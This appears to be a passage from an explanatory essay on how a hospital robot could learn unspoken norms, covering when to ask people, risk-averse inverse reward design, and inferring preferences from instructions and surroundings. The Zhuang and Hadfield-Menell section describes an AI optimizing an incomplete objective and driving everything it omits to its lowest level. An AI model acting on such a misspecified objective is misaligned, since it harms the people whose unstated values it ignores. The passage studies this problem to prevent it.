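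A proof shows that maximizing average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget would have been enough for everyone, and that suitable importance weights can fix this. In tests with synthetic preferences, human answers to 20% of the questions closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI predictions alone and training on all the true answers.

This matters for norms that protect a few people, such as patients who are learning to walk again. Patients made none of the hospital's recordings, so they would have to be on the list of people to ask. But the hospital still has to choose the importance weights, and representing someone's preferences accurately doesn't settle whether their norm belongs in the norm set.

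### What to do before there is an answer

Ruth may not be available when the robot meets its first patient. With the same losses as before (3 for wrongly ignoring the norm, 1 for needlessly following it), the expected loss is 1 − p for giving way and 3p for not giving way, where p is the chance that the norm matters. A reliable answer would remove the expected loss from whichever action the robot would otherwise choose. The last column includes an assumed loss of 5 for the time that asking takes from someone.

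| Chance the norm matters | Loss if the robot gives way | Loss if it doesn't | Better choice | Patients needed to repay the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.15 | Don't give way | 34 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | Either | 7 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.20 | Give way | 9 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 2.70 | Give way | 50 |

At 40%, the robot should give way for now. If it expects to meet at least nine patients, it should also ask about the norm. If ignoring the norm could injure someone, raising the loss from 3 to 30, the robot should give way whenever the chance is above about 3%.

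A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the robot does. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies this idea to a task with 1,000 combinations of situation and action. The learner asked nothing about most of them and up to eight questions about a few that had a large effect. It found the best policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while remaining very uncertain about most of the reward. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also lets the robot choose the form of the question, based on how much it expects to learn from the answer.

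Some researchers make the robot more cautious than it would be if it only minimized expected loss. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a robot meets lava, which its designer never considered when writing the reward. The robot treats the written reward as evidence only about the terrain types the designer had in mind, so it is uncertain about the value of lava. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a robot that maximizes expected reward acts as if each weight equaled its average, however uncertain the robot is about the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot risk-averse, and it went round the lava.

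*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on this by subtracting the variance of the reward from its average. The robot's actions became safer, but it took routes with much lower reward while its uncertainty was still high.

In the hospital, this rule has the same weakness as cautious scoring of chatbot responses, because its choice depends on whether the learner describes the uncertainty as being about complying with the norm or about breaking it. With a 40% chance that giving way is worth 4, doing so has an average net reward of 0.6 and a variance of 3.84. Subtracting the variance gives −3.24, so the robot wouldn't give way if the uncertainty is described as being about complying. Comparing expected losses gives the same answer under either description.

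Leaving the weight at zero until someone answers isn't neutral either. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose objective covers only some of the things a person values, in a world where improving one of those things limits the others. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every valued thing missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. Ruth doesn't care about giving way but still does it on 27% of occasions, whereas a robot that maximized her fitted reward would never give way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can improve the outcome by updating the objective at intervals, which is a reason to keep asking after the robot has started work.

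### Instructions and surroundings

People often talk about a task while demonstrating it, and what they say can show what they are attending to. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives each instruction to a language model, which marks the parts of the scene that are relevant to the instruction. The learner then receives a penalty if the reward it assigns changes when an irrelevant part changes. With an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", this prevents the robot from learning accidental patterns in how the person moved around the table. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that only added the instruction to the reward model's input.

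If the instruction is just "stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. It found the right meaning 76.4% of the time.

This approach could make an omission worse when demonstrations are partial. If Ruth says "keep it quiet by the wards", the language model may mark patients as irrelevant, and the penalty would then push the robot to ignore them. Comparing her trip with the shortest path wouldn't help, because she didn't go out of her way for anyone. In the experiments, the instructions came from the simulated person's true preferences, so they didn't leave out a norm that mattered. The hospital could safely take Ruth's words to mean that she was thinking about noise, but not that nothing else matters.

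The building itself may contain evidence from people who never gave a demonstration. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Nobody has mentioned the vase, but someone has been walking about the room and it is still intact, so they probably took care not to break it. The method scores each possible reward by how likely it makes the state s₀ in which the robot finds the room:

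P(s₀ | θ) = the sum of P(τ | θ) over every past trajectory τ that ends in s₀

In small simulated rooms, the robot learned to avoid breaking a vase and a toy train, and to collect apples after finding some in a basket. It failed when the vase was far from the person's route, because the vase would have survived whether or not the person cared about it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to more complex simulated robots, which could reproduce a particular skill from a single state.

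*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet with no footprints, which suggests that people have been walking round it. In the hospital, parked trolleys could provide similar evidence. If ten people each left a trolley in the corridor and chose a side at random, the chance of all ten being on the right would be about 0.1%, so a corridor like that probably has a reason behind it. The reason could be a norm of keeping the left side free, or just that the sockets are on the right. Keeping quiet and giving way leave no such traces. A single person who ignores a norm can also hide the care that everyone else takes, if one lapse leaves a lasting mark like a footprint on the carpet.

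Shah and colleagues suggest treating the surroundings as the work of several people who have different tasks but share background conditions, such as not breaking vases. They also suggest that when the surroundings conflict with the robot's instructions, the robot should point this out and ask. If every trolley is on the right but no porter's trips show concern for the left side, the hospital's robot can ask the ward about that specific mismatch.
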